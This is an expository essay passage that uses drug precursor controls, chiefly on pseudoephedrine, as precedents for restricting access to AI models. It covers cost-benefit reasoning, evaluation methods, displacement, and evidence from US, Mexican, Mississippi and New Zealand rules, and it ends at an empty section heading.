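# Controls on chemicals, medicines, firearms and encryption as precedents for restricting access to AI models

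## What an access regime is and what a precedent can show

An access regime is a set of rules for who may obtain a dual-use good, in what form and on what conditions. Dual-use goods are goods, services or information with both lawful and harmful uses. Governments have long run access regimes for chemicals, medicines, firearms and encryption, and governments and AI companies now also restrict access to some AI models. Researchers have had decades to study the older regimes, so they are the obvious place to look for precedents.

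Pseudoephedrine is a cold medicine that relieves a blocked nose, but illicit laboratories use it to make methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the rules for buying it in *Legal Requirements for the Sale and Purchase of Drug Products Containing Pseudoephedrine*. Under a law signed in 2006, buyers don't need a prescription, but sellers must keep the product out of customers' reach, check photo identification, record the sale in a logbook and limit how much each person can buy in a month.

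That one transaction illustrates most of the vocabulary of access regimes. Pseudoephedrine is a precursor, meaning a chemical that people use to make a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. The control point is the stage at which a regime acts, which here is an ingredient. Anyone with identification may buy it, but the rules limit how much is sold. Other regimes act on the handler, the buyer, the border or a running service. The pharmacist is a gatekeeper, the person or firm that must approve or refuse access. Gatekeepers usually have no part in the crime, but they are useful because they can withhold something the criminal needs.

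Diversion is the movement of a good from lawful supply into misuse, as when a customer buys the permitted amount and sells it to a methamphetamine cook. Displacement is the replacement of a blocked source, good or method by another, which offsets part of the control's effect. It occurs when the cook gives up on pharmacies and finds a foreign supplier or a different recipe.

The rules also burden people who have nothing to do with methamphetamine. Compliance cost is what sellers, buyers and the state spend to follow and enforce the rules, including on locked cabinets, staff training and time at the till. Exclusion cost is the loss to lawful users whom the regime refuses, delays or deters. In the FDA guidance, someone with chronic sinus problems asks whether the law will limit how much they can get, and the answer is yes.

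An access regime differs from both a ban and a tax. A ban shuts out lawful users too, so all the value of lawful use is lost. A tax raises the price for every buyer and lets them decide whether to buy, which screens buyers poorly when someone making illegal drugs from cold medicine will pay more than someone with a cold.

Under liability, the sale goes ahead and a court makes someone pay if harm follows. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), an economic analysis of accident risks, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set in advance: whether private parties or the authority know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm in full, whether that party would be sued at all, and what each system costs to administer. The list is also useful for deliberate misuse. An illicit drug maker or a bomber is hard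 to find and rarely able to compensate anyone, which favours acting beforehand. But a manufacturer often understands its product and customers better than an agency does, which can favour liability. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found in a formal model that using both is generally better than relying on one, because regulators misjudge risks and some of those who cause harm are not sued or cannot pay.

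AI models meet the definition of a dual-use good. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gave the example of systems that find software vulnerabilities, which help both defenders and attackers. It proposed that researchers explore "central access licensing models" and draw lessons from other dual-use technologies. How much a regime can do depends on who holds the weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. With a hosted model, the weights stay with the provider and users reach the model over a network, so the provider can refuse requests, keep logs, close accounts or tighten the rules later. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer decides only whether to publish them, and afterwards cannot recall the copies or stop users from training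 the safeguards away. Hosting does not prevent displacement, though. Brundage and colleagues observed that other people reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks.

### Gains, losses and displacement

A simple equation keeps the gains and losses of a regime apart:

**net benefit = H × b × (1 − d) − C − E**

H is the harm from misuse without the control, b is the share of misuse that the control blocks, and d is the share of that blocked misuse that displacement restores. C is the compliance cost and E is the exclusion cost. All money amounts cover the same period, such as a year.

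Take some invented numbers. Misuse of a chemical does $100 million of harm a year, and a new rule blocks 40 percent of it. Compliance costs $10 million and exclusion $15 million. If nobody finds a way round the rule, it prevents $40 million of harm for $25 million and leaves a net benefit of $15 million. The result then depends on d:

| Displacement (d) | Harm prevented | C + E | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
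| 0% | $40m | $25m | +$15m |
| 25% | $30m | $25m | +$5m |
| 37.5% | $25m | $25m | 0 |
| 50% | $20m | $25m | −$5m |
| 75% | $10m | $25m | −$15m |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

The rule blocks 40 percent of misuse in every row, as its drafters intended, but in the bottom two rows society would be better off without it. The break-even point is d = 1 − (C + E) / (H × b), which rises with the size of the harm, H. If H is raised to $1 billion and everything else stays the same, the rule's benefits exceed its costs until displacement passes about 94 percent. A control can therefore be worth having against a very large harm even if most of the misuse it blocks moves elsewhere. But many of the largest harms have rarely or never happened, and for those H is a guess.

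The shares b and d are shares of harm, so counting offenders can mislead. A rule that stops 40 percent of misusers, all of them amateurs, may block far less than 40 percent of the damage. The share d can also fall outside the range from zero to one. It exceeds one if the substitute is more dangerous than the original, and it is negative if the control discourages misuse that it does not directly touch.

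E is the easiest term to leave out, because forgone purchases produce no invoices, but it belongs in the sum. In its guidelines for economic analyses, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) advises that a complete estimate of social cost includes the present and future consumption that people forgo because of a regulation. The agency also warns against confusing transfers with costs. A licence fee is a transfer from a buyer to the state, and only the labour and materials used to run the licence system are a cost to society as a whole.

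*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed more than 100 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the review found displacement in 26 percent of the tests for it, and benefits spreading beyond the target in 27 percent. The center adds that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gain. The 26 percent is a share of tests, so it is not an estimate of d.

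They may also miss a good deal of displaced crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a review of policing concentrated on small high-crime areas, notes that most tests checked only whether crime had moved nearby. Those tests would not detect offenders who switched to another city or another kind of crime. The policing research is a good reason not to assume that d equals one, but it gives much less guidance on organised drug producers, who have customers waiting and money to find a new supply.

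### Evidence that a control reduced harm

A fall in harm after a law passes is weak evidence that the law caused it, though officials often cite such falls in a law's defence. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) showed this with a well-documented case. On 23 December 1955, after a year of record road deaths, Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence. Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff credited the programme with saving forty lives.

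Campbell and Ross listed six other possible causes of such a fall. A separate event, such as dry weather, might have made the roads safer. A long-term trend, such as better roads or medical care, might have continued. Publicity about the 1955 deaths might have made drivers careful. Officials might have changed how they counted. Annual figures also vary by chance, and the drop in 1956 was less than half the rise the year before.

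The sixth explanation, and the most serious here, is regression to the mean. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does. Connecticut's 1955 total was the highest in the series, which is probably why the governor acted, but it is also a reason to expect a better 1956 even if the governor had done nothing. The same doubt applies to access laws that a legislature passes in response to a spike in overdoses or a notorious attack.

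Comparing Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts gave limited help in judging whether the crackdown reduced deaths. Death rates fell in all five states in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. Over the next three years, Connecticut kept improving and the gap between it and its neighbours widened, which regression to the mean does not plausibly explain. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had followed a sustained downward trend, but they found no unequivocal proof that the crackdown caused it.

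People also worked around the rule. Before the crackdown, almost no suspensions were for driving on an already suspended licence; afterwards 4 to 6 percent were, though stricter checks may account for some of the increase. Courts also found a larger share of accused speeders not guilty. The value of b depends on what drivers, police and judges do, and can be well below what one would expect from the text of a law.

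Three research designs improve on the simple before-and-after comparison.

In an **interrupted time series**, researchers take many observations from before the law, project their trend forward as if the law had never come, and measure how far events departed from the projection. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, worked through the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. Their general model is

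Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the harm, T counts the months, and X is 0 before the law and 1 after it. The starting level is β₀ and the existing trend is β₁. A sudden jump when the law begins appears in β₂, and a change in the slope afterwards in β₃. They had 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events and, expecting a quick effect, left the slope term out. Admissions came out 11 percent below the projection. After adjustment for the seasons and for extra variability in the counts, the plausible range for the fall ran from about 5 to 16 percent.

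Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the expected shape of the effect before looking at the outcome data, because someone who tries several shapes will eventually find one that fits random variation. The method's main weakness is that another event at about the same time can also affect the outcome. In the Italian case, for example, hospitals had been gradually adopting a new diagnostic test for heart attacks. The method works best for harms that respond quickly and appear often in the statistics. Overdose deaths can meet those conditions, but terrorist attacks with chemicals are so rare that there is hardly a trend to project.

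A **comparison of staggered adoption** is possible when several places pass the same law in different years. Researchers take the change in harm where the law is in force and subtract the change over the same years in places that have not yet adopted it. This removes the effect of anything that affects all the places equally, such as a recession. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, showed that if adoption dates are random, the standard version of this calculation gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the law's effects. Legislatures do not choose their dates at random, however, and if the worst-hit states act first, regression to the mean again distorts the estimate.

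Displacement can also distort the comparison. If traffickers respond to a law by moving to a neighbouring state, harm falls in the state with the law and rises in the state without it, so subtracting one change from the other counts the move twice as a benefit of the law. Campbell and Ross pointed out that the comparison would instead understate the effect of Connecticut's crackdown if the crackdown also slowed drivers in neighbouring states.

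A **synthetic control** is useful when a single place passes a law and no other place is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers combine several places without the law, perhaps half of one state, 30 percent of another and 20 percent of a third. They choose the proportions so that the mixture matches the real place's record of harm for years before the law. If the two records diverge after the law, the gap is the estimated effect. To check it, researchers repeat the process for places that never passed the law. If they find gaps of the same size there, the original result could easily be chance. The estimate is unreliable if the mixture matched poorly before the law, and this method too goes wrong if the law pushed harm into the comparison places.

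With any of these designs, the result depends heavily on which harm the researchers measure. A study of laboratories that use pseudoephedrine estimates roughly H × b, the misuse that the control blocked. A study of all deaths from methamphetamine comes closer to H × b × (1 − d), because it also captures the people who switched to another source. Both studies can be correct even if the first finds a large benefit from a law and the second finds almost none.

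Even a sound estimate describes one regime over one good in one period. It is informative about another good to the extent that the same causes operate there, for instance a similar supply of substitutes or gatekeepers who know as much about their customers. Judging that takes more than the final figure for harm, so four questions apply to each of the older regimes:

1. How does it work? What is the control point, who is the gatekeeper, and what must a person show to get access?
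2. What do sellers, buyers and the state spend on it?
3. Which lawful users does it exclude, and what do they lose?
4. What happened to harm, compared with what would probably have happened without the regime?

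## Drug precursor chemicals and control of an ingredient

Governments control pseudoephedrine at several points, the last of which is the pharmacy counter. Before that, the ingredient passes through a factory, an exporter, an importer and a wholesaler, each with its own rules. Governments act this early in the supply chain because an illegal drug maker can hide a laboratory but still has to get chemicals from somebody. As Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) note in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, making pseudoephedrine or its close relative ephedrine takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so officials have fairly few producers to watch.

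Part of the idea came from a campaign against methaqualone, a sedative once widely abused in the United States as Quaalude. Gene Haislip of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) told PBS that the campaign had beaten the traffickers. Agents in South America then urged him to do the same with the chemicals from the United States that were used to make cocaine. Governments have since applied similar rules to some ingredients of explosives, but researchers have far more data on drugs.

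### Rules from the border to the pharmacy

Article 12 of the 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking sets the international rules and sorts chemicals into two tables. Table I has the stricter rules and includes ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and potassium permanganate, a chemical that cocaine producers use. Table II is mostly solvents and acids that ordinary industry buys in huge quantities. Countries that have joined the convention must monitor trade in both groups and seize shipments when they have enough evidence of illicit use.

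For a Table I chemical, an importing country can also ask for notice of exports. The exporting country must then tell it, before the goods leave, who is sending and receiving them, how much is coming, and when and where the shipment should arrive. Officials in the importing country can check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for that much, and object if not. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, has run an online system for these notices since 2006.

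US law has two lists of its own. List I holds the chemicals that matter most to drug makers, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and List II holds solvents and other reagents. A firm that distributes List I chemicals must register with the DEA. Sellers must identify their customers, keep records of sales above a threshold quantity and report orders that look suspicious, for instance because of their size or payment method. Importers and exporters must normally notify the DEA 15 days before a shipment above the threshold. These duties make the wholesaler a gatekeeper, much like the pharmacist. The DEA warns firms in a notice, *Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products are used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture*, that they "need to know their customers".

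The DEA can also stop a shipment. It once suspended the import of 3,000 kilograms of ephedrine from India, which a US importer was bringing in for PDK Laboratories. The DEA's reason was that products made from PDK's earlier imports had turned up at methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites.

The early US rules had large gaps. According to Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, the first law, passed in 1988, covered the two chemicals as bulk powder but not as tablets. A 1993 law extended the controls to ephedrine tablets. Record-keeping for those tablets began on 16 April 1994, and the DEA soon noticed that illicit laboratories had changed precursors, as it reported in *Combination Ephedrine And Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized At Clandestine Methamphetamine Laboratories*. Congress tightened the rules on other medicines in 1996 and again in 2000, when it cut the threshold for a sale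 to 9 grams, but both times it exempted blister packs, the foil sheets in which most cold tablets come. Methamphetamine producers moved to whatever remained exempt. Lobbying helps to explain the gaps. *Lobbyists and loopholes*, a newspaper investigation, describes how the medicine industry stalled three major attempts to regulate over a decade by invoking the needs of tens of millions of people with colds and asthma.

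The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in 2006, ended the blister-pack exemption. It requires pharmacies to keep logbooks and check buyers' identity, and it caps each buyer at 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day and 9 grams in 30 days. An adult who takes the maximum labelled dose every day needs about 7 grams in 30 days, so the cap rarely stops a single patient, but it can stop a parent buying for a family. Thirty-five states had passed their own retail restrictions from 2004 onwards. Many states later linked their pharmacies' logbooks electronically, and Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a prescription.

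### The supply shock of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government acted against suppliers who were diverting precursors to illicit laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, and admissions for drug treatment by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, and felony arrests for methamphetamine by 50 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

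The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

This is still unusually good evidence that controlling an ingredient can reduce harm. The change was abrupt and very large, it interrupted a rising trend, and several separate measures moved together. Hospital admissions for heroin and cocaine would probably have fallen too if hospitals had changed how they kept records or if drug use in general had declined, but they did not. Even this drastic shortage did not noticeably reduce the theft and violence that surround drug markets, which people often cite to justify drug controls.

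The benefit of the action depends on how long its effect lasted as well as on its peak. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) had made this point in an editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, noting that earlier studies tended to measure the height of the spike rather than the whole area under the curve. If, for example, hospital admissions fell by half immediately and then recovered in a straight line over eighteen months, the action would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions.

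Closing suppliers that served illegal drug makers probably placed little burden on lawful users, such as people buying cold medicine. Government spending was also modest. In the mid-2000s, the DEA spent about $20 million a year tracking the flow of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, compared with $700 million for destroying coca plants in South America, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

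Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg warn against generalising from a shock of this size. An ordinary control makes a drug only a little harder to get, and may mainly deter the people least addicted and least involved in crime.

### Wholesale and retail controls compared

In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed the quantitative studies of precursor rules up to early 2024. The 26 studies they selected from more than 11,000 search results examined 37 interventions. Twenty-three of the studies concerned methamphetamine and 20 came from the United States. The reviewers judged 14 interventions effective and 23 ineffective. They did not calculate an average effect because the rules, places and outcomes differed too much for one to be meaningful.

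Upstream controls did better. Five of the 10 wholesale interventions worked, and so did both closures of companies that were diverting chemicals, compared with 7 of the 25 retail interventions. The reported effects also differed in kind:

| Control | Where it acted | Reported result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical controls, 1989 | Wholesale | Heroin price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
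| US chemical controls, 1989 | Wholesale | Methamphetamine hospital admissions in California down 35% | Up to 3 years |
| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Supplier | Past-month methamphetamine use in the US down 45% | Partial recovery by 2013 |
| US state retail laws, 2004–06 | Retail | Laboratories down 36%; no change in price or consumption | Not applicable to price or consumption |
| US federal retail law, 2006 | Retail | No change in laboratory seizures in Oregon or Mississippi | No effect found |
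| Mississippi prescription rule, 2010 | Retail | Small laboratories down 77%; no change in price | Two years studied |

*Selected results from the review by Giommoni and colleagues.*

The 36 percent in the table comes from Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, who used the staggered dates of the state laws to estimate their effects. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent. Domestic production fell by less, about 25 percent, because the laboratories that closed were mostly small. Yet they found no rise in price, no significant change in positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients, and no change in drug arrests, apparently because users were getting methamphetamine from elsewhere.

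*Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production...* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) compared Mississippi with a synthetic control and found a similar split, with fewer small laboratories seized but no change in the price of methamphetamine. In the two years after the law took effect, police seized 766 of these laboratories in Mississippi, 77 percent fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic control. The same test on other states produced no gap as large.

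The gap may be overstated. Tennessee, Missouri and Kentucky made up nearly three quarters of the synthetic control, and police reported that groups from Mississippi had started buying pseudoephedrine in neighbouring states, including Tennessee. If some producers also moved to states in the control, the comparison counted them twice, once as a fall in Mississippi and again as a rise in the control. The drop itself is not in question, because Mississippi's own count fell by about two thirds from its peak.

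Most of the small laboratories can disappear without affecting the price because they made little of the total supply. The DEA estimated at the time that Mexican trafficking organisations made about 80 percent of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed. Most laboratories that police found in the United States made less than two ounces at a time. Large producers did not depend on shop purchases, so counting laboratories greatly exaggerates the share of supply that a retail law can reach.

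For the same reason, the figure of 14 effective interventions can mislead. A rule that closed small laboratories but left consumption unchanged can count as effective, as can one that halved hospital admissions. The review also counts the 1995 US regulation and that year's supplier closure separately, although they came within months of each other and the studies attribute much the same fall to both.

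The difference in results between wholesale and retail controls may also partly reflect timing. Most of the successful US wholesale controls on methamphetamine date from 1989 to 1997, while the retail laws came after 2004, when Mexican production was growing. By then, a new US wholesale rule might also have had disappointing results. The 2007 closure of a company in Mexico is evidence that upstream action could still work, at least when it hit the large producers' own supply. The authorities accused the company of illicitly importing more than 60 tons of pseudoephedrine, according to *Essential/precursor chemicals and drug consumption* (Cunningham, Liu and Callaghan, 2016).

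Upstream controls failed when they did not cover the chemicals that producers used. In 2005 the United States regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a heroin precursor, but heroin's price and purity did not change. Heroin producers were mostly using the pure chemical, which had been regulated since 1989. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the 2005 rule may still have kept producers from turning to the mixtures as a fallback, which is possible, though a study of prices cannot show it.

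### Sodium permanganate and the doubts about large effects

The longest-lasting effect in the review followed US controls on sodium permanganate, which can be used to make cocaine. It is a close substitute for potassium permanganate, which US rules had covered since 1989. US production and exports of sodium permanganate surged in the early 2000s, and the United States added it to List II in December 2006. The US price of cocaine then doubled and its purity fell by 35 percent. The number of people who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 percent, and the number who had used it in the past month fell by 29 percent. Researchers tracked these outcomes for five, seven or eight years, depending on the outcome, and found little or no return to earlier levels.

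By contrast, the effects of methamphetamine controls usually faded within two years. Giommoni and colleagues think this is because methamphetamine makers can easily change precursors and move their operations, while cocaine makers have fewer usable substitutes and less freedom to relocate.

A one-third fall in a country's cocaine users would be a remarkably large effect for a rule about one industrial chemical. Giommoni and colleagues ask for stronger evidence and quote Caulkins, who had earlier described such findings as "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". They propose a good test, which is to check whether cocaine prices and purity also changed in other countries that import from South America, as they should have if the rule disrupted production there. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* is more sceptical. It treats the falls in cocaine availability after the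 US controls of 1989 and 2006 as temporary and their cause as unclear.

The 2006 change has at least one other possible explanation. In the same month that the rule took effect, Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón, sent troops against the country's trafficking organisations, which carried much of the cocaine bound for the United States. The effects of two events in the same month are hard to separate in a time series. But Mexican groups also supplied heroin and marijuana, and use of those drugs did not change, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

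A team led by J. K. Cunningham, who is not the Cunningham of the Mississippi synthetic-control study, produced 11 of the 26 studies in the review, including the only ones on the price and purity of heroin and cocaine. If the team's usual methods have a flaw, many of the findings share it. Seven of the 26 studies had a high risk that some other event had influenced the outcome. None of the 26 examined in depth how strictly officials enforced the rules, and none covered fentanyl.

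Reuter and Caulkins raised the problem of confirmation at the start of this line of research. They were responding to a study in which J. K. Cunningham and Liu linked US rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997 to steep falls in methamphetamine hospital admissions in western states. If use had really fallen, they argued, other indicators should have fallen with it. They checked several:

- **1989:** National emergency-department reports of methamphetamine fell by 40 percent, but reports of other drugs fell by 25 percent. Colombia and the United States had just begun a crackdown on cocaine, and something was evidently reducing reports of all drugs at once.
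- **1995:** Methamphetamine reports fell by 31 percent while those for other drugs rose by 6 percent. The share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive dropped from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. Treatment admissions fell as well.
- **1997:** Emergency reports fell by 33 percent, but treatment admissions did not fall. Among five western cities with high methamphetamine use, positive tests among people under arrest declined only in San Diego.

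On this evidence, the 1995 effect is the best established of the three, but the price data conflict. The official price series that Reuter and Caulkins used shows no increase in 1995, whereas Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price had tripled. Quarterly national averages could partly hide a spike of less than four months, but they would probably still show some trace of it.

None of these controls has made methamphetamine scarce in the long run. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine*, cites an average purity of 91.3 percent for methamphetamine from street-level dealers, about what it was before the 1995 shock. A gram costs around $46, roughly half the price of a gram of cocaine. Most of the supply now comes from Mexico.

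### The cost to people with colds

Reuter and Caulkins also asked how much regulatory burden came with the benefits, and how much harder it became for patients to get medicines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to answer part of that question in *Drug Control* (2013), which compared electronic tracking with prescription rules.

Tracking is the less restrictive of the two controls. Pharmacies with linked logbooks can refuse customers who have already reached their purchase limit at another shop or in another participating state, while everyone else buys as before. Manufacturers pay to run the main system. In 2011 it covered 11 states, recorded about 15.5 million purchases and blocked about 435,000 attempted purchases, fewer than 3 percent of the total.

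Tracking did not reduce the number of laboratories. Police in Kentucky reported 442 laboratory incidents in 2008, the year tracking began, and 1,758 in 2011. Incidents also rose steeply in Oklahoma and Tennessee. GAO attributes the increase partly to a new small-scale production method and partly to "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits many people to each buy the legal amount. A box that costs $7 or less in a shop can resell for $30 to $100. Police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases.

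Blocking sales also made some police investigations harder. Earlier systems in Indiana and Tennessee let excessive purchases go through and flagged them, which gave officers a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. When software blocked the sale instead, the buyer had committed no purchase offence and officers had less evidence.

Prescription rules seem to have done more to reduce the number of laboratories, though GAO's evidence is mixed. In its statistical model, Oregon's rule was associated with a fall of more than 90 percent in the rate of laboratory incidents. In 2012, however, J. K. Cunningham and colleagues had found that the rule had no effect. Incidents in Oregon had already dropped by 63 percent before the rule began, and between 2005 and 2011 they fell by 76 to 94 percent in the neighbouring states, none of which required a prescription. Mississippi is the better test, because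 it still had many laboratories when it introduced its rule.

Mississippi also provides the best figures on lost sales. Consumers there obtained about 749,000 packs of pseudoephedrine products in 2009, the last full year before the rule, and about 191,000 in 2011. Some of the missing 558,000 packs had presumably been going to laboratories, which the rule was meant to prevent. Other buyers crossed the state line. People with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states after those states joined the tracking system. The rest were cold sufferers who switched to something else or went without. GAO could not tell how many buyers fell into each group, so it could not estimate the burden on consumers. Pharmacy boards in both states reported few complaints, but nobody had surveyed patients since the rules took effect.

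Laboratory cleanup in Mississippi cost over $1 million in 2010 and less than $400,000 in 2011. Spread over the roughly 730,000 packs that shops sold without a prescription in 2009, the saving is roughly 80 cents a pack, less than most people would pay to avoid a call to a doctor. Savings on cleanup alone do not justify the rule, but preventing burns, fires and harm to children could. The number of children whom Mississippi officials recorded as endangered by drugs fell by 81 percent in the rule's first year. In neighbouring Tennessee, officials estimated that foster care for a child from a laboratory home cost $108 a day for an average of about 400 days, or about $43,000 in total.

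It also matters whether cold sufferers had a good alternative. Manufacturers had reformulated many products with phenylephrine, a decongestant that nobody can turn into methamphetamine and that shops can sell from open shelves. Its sales in Mississippi fell by about 4 percent between 2009 and 2011, although product recalls may have contributed. If patients had found it a fair replacement, sales should have risen when the state began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine.

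Advisers to the FDA reviewed phenylephrine in 2007 and concluded that the standard 10-milligram oral dose was effective. In September 2023 a new panel examined larger and better trials, in which the drug had done no better than a placebo, and voted 16 to 0 that the standard oral dose does not work. In November 2024 the FDA proposed removing phenylephrine from the list of permitted oral decongestants. For well over a decade, the main substitute for pseudoephedrine on open shelves had done nothing for a blocked nose, so people whom the rules steered away from pseudoephedrine lost more than officials had assumed.

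New Zealand made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in March 2011, and its government published regular reports on the methamphetamine market. *Pseudoregulation* (Crampton, 2023), an opinion article from a think tank critical of the rule, reviews those reports. The average price of methamphetamine rose from about NZ$700 a gram in 2008 to just over NZ$800 in 2011, then fell back to about the 2009 baseline by late 2014. By 2017/18 the median price was NZ$500. Border seizures had shifted sharply towards finished methamphetamine. Reported use fell from 2.2 percent of the population in 2007/08 to 0.9 percent in 2014/15. But a rule that works by making a drug scarce cannot easily explain a fall in use while the drug was getting cheaper and users found it easier to buy.

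Oregon and Mississippi dropped their prescription requirements for pseudoephedrine in January 2022. New Zealand's parliament reversed its rule in 2024, and pharmacies there can again sell the drug without a prescription.

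## Displacement and how long precursor controls last

By the time Oregon and Mississippi dropped their prescription rules, most of the methamphetamine in the United States came from Mexican producers who did not need American pharmacies. This kind of displacement helps explain why so many precursor controls lost their effect. Production or purchasing can move elsewhere, producers can switch to another input, and dealers or users can switch to another product.

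### Other places, inputs and products

The Czech Republic tightened its rules on retail sales of methamphetamine precursors in 2009, but neither arrests nor hospital admissions for non-fatal poisoning fell. Giommoni and colleagues report that the researchers who studied the change think better-organised criminal groups took over the trade and bought their precursors in neighbouring countries with looser rules.

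Canada introduced federal precursor rules in three phases between January 2003 and January 2004. Methamphetamine purity in the United States rose by about 16 percentage points after the first phase and 14 after the second, then fell by 14 after the third. In Canada, hospital admissions for methamphetamine rose by about a fifth after each of the last two phases. Giommoni and colleagues conclude that the rules backfired because Mexican producers filled the gap. But replacement suppliers would normally restore a market rather than improve it, so the general growth of Mexican production in those years may explain much of the rise.

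Mexico's own controls led producers to switch precursors. The government restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from 2005 and then banned them. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that Mexican methamphetamine production fell in 2007 and 2008 but surged again once producers got around the controls. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, linked the restrictions to the spread in the United States of less potent methamphetamine made from a different precursor. Displacement was incomplete for a time because buyers got a weaker drug.

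Some producers now avoid the lists by using "designer precursors", chemicals created to fall outside the rules that are easy to turn into a controlled ingredient. Officials can list each one only after they discover it, and by then a chemist may have prepared the next. China, a major source of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, listed seven more precursors in September 2024 and another two in July 2025, according to Liu's (2026) statement to a congressional subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*. Many designer precursors have no lawful use, so banning them affects almost no legitimate buyers.

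A government can also list a whole chemical family at once, as China did with fentanyl and related substances in 2019. According to Liu, Chinese suppliers then shifted from finished fentanyl to precursors, and production grew in Mexico. The broader list closed off the switch to unlisted variants of fentanyl but encouraged this other kind of displacement.

The best-documented switch to another product followed a heroin shortage in Australia around 2000, after the authorities closed a major supply route. Deaths from opioid overdoses fell by 60 percent, but methamphetamine use increased. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* treats the Australian case as a warning that new harms usually cancel the gain. Peter Reuter, a drug-policy researcher who questioned the early precursor studies, told the magazine that a fair reading would still show substantial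 benefits. The switch from prescription painkillers to heroin is better known. For precursor controls, Giommoni and colleagues found no evidence that users moved to other drugs.

### How imports blunted the effect on price

In *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, Freylejer and Orr (2023) measured displacement to another country after the American precursor laws of 2004 to 2006. They compared changes in laboratory seizures across regions and found that the laws had the largest effect in the middle of the country. That pattern makes sense if regions differ in how easily dealers can replace local methamphetamine with Mexican supplies. They then used seizures and prices to estimate a model of the market.

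The laws raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. A quantity that used to cost $100 to make now cost between $214 and $290. Without extra imports, and if producers passed on the whole increase, the price would have risen by the same percentages. Imports from Mexico reduced the effect on price by 62 to 83 percent, so between 17 and 38 percent of it remained:

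- 38 percent of a 114 percent increase is about 43 percent.
- 17 percent of a 190 percent increase is about 32 percent.

These results fit the regional estimates that Giommoni and colleagues take from the paper. Prices rose by 30 to 35 percent near the Mexican border and by 40 to 55 percent in the areas farthest from it. Imports' share of the market rose from around 60 percent to between 75 and 85 percent near the border, and from 40 percent to between 60 and 75 percent in the most distant areas.

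The remaining price increase of a third to a half would be large in most markets, though Giommoni and colleagues call it minimal. Their finding also conflicts with the study by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg and the synthetic-control study of Mississippi, which both found no increase.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. Methamphetamine crosses state lines easily, so a shortage in one state could push up prices in its neighbours, and a comparison between states would miss that. Freylejer and Orr compare the market with that of a modelled country without controls. Their method can detect a price rise that affects every state, but the result depends on assumptions about how producers and importers behave.

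Displacement thus cancelled most of the effect on price by one estimate and apparently all of it by the others. Since d is a share of harm, not of the price effect, to estimate it we would also need to know how much people cut back when methamphetamine becomes more expensive and whether some of them steal to pay for it. One study in the 2025 review found that larceny and burglary rose by 3 to 4 percent after the state laws.

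### Temporary gains and permanent costs

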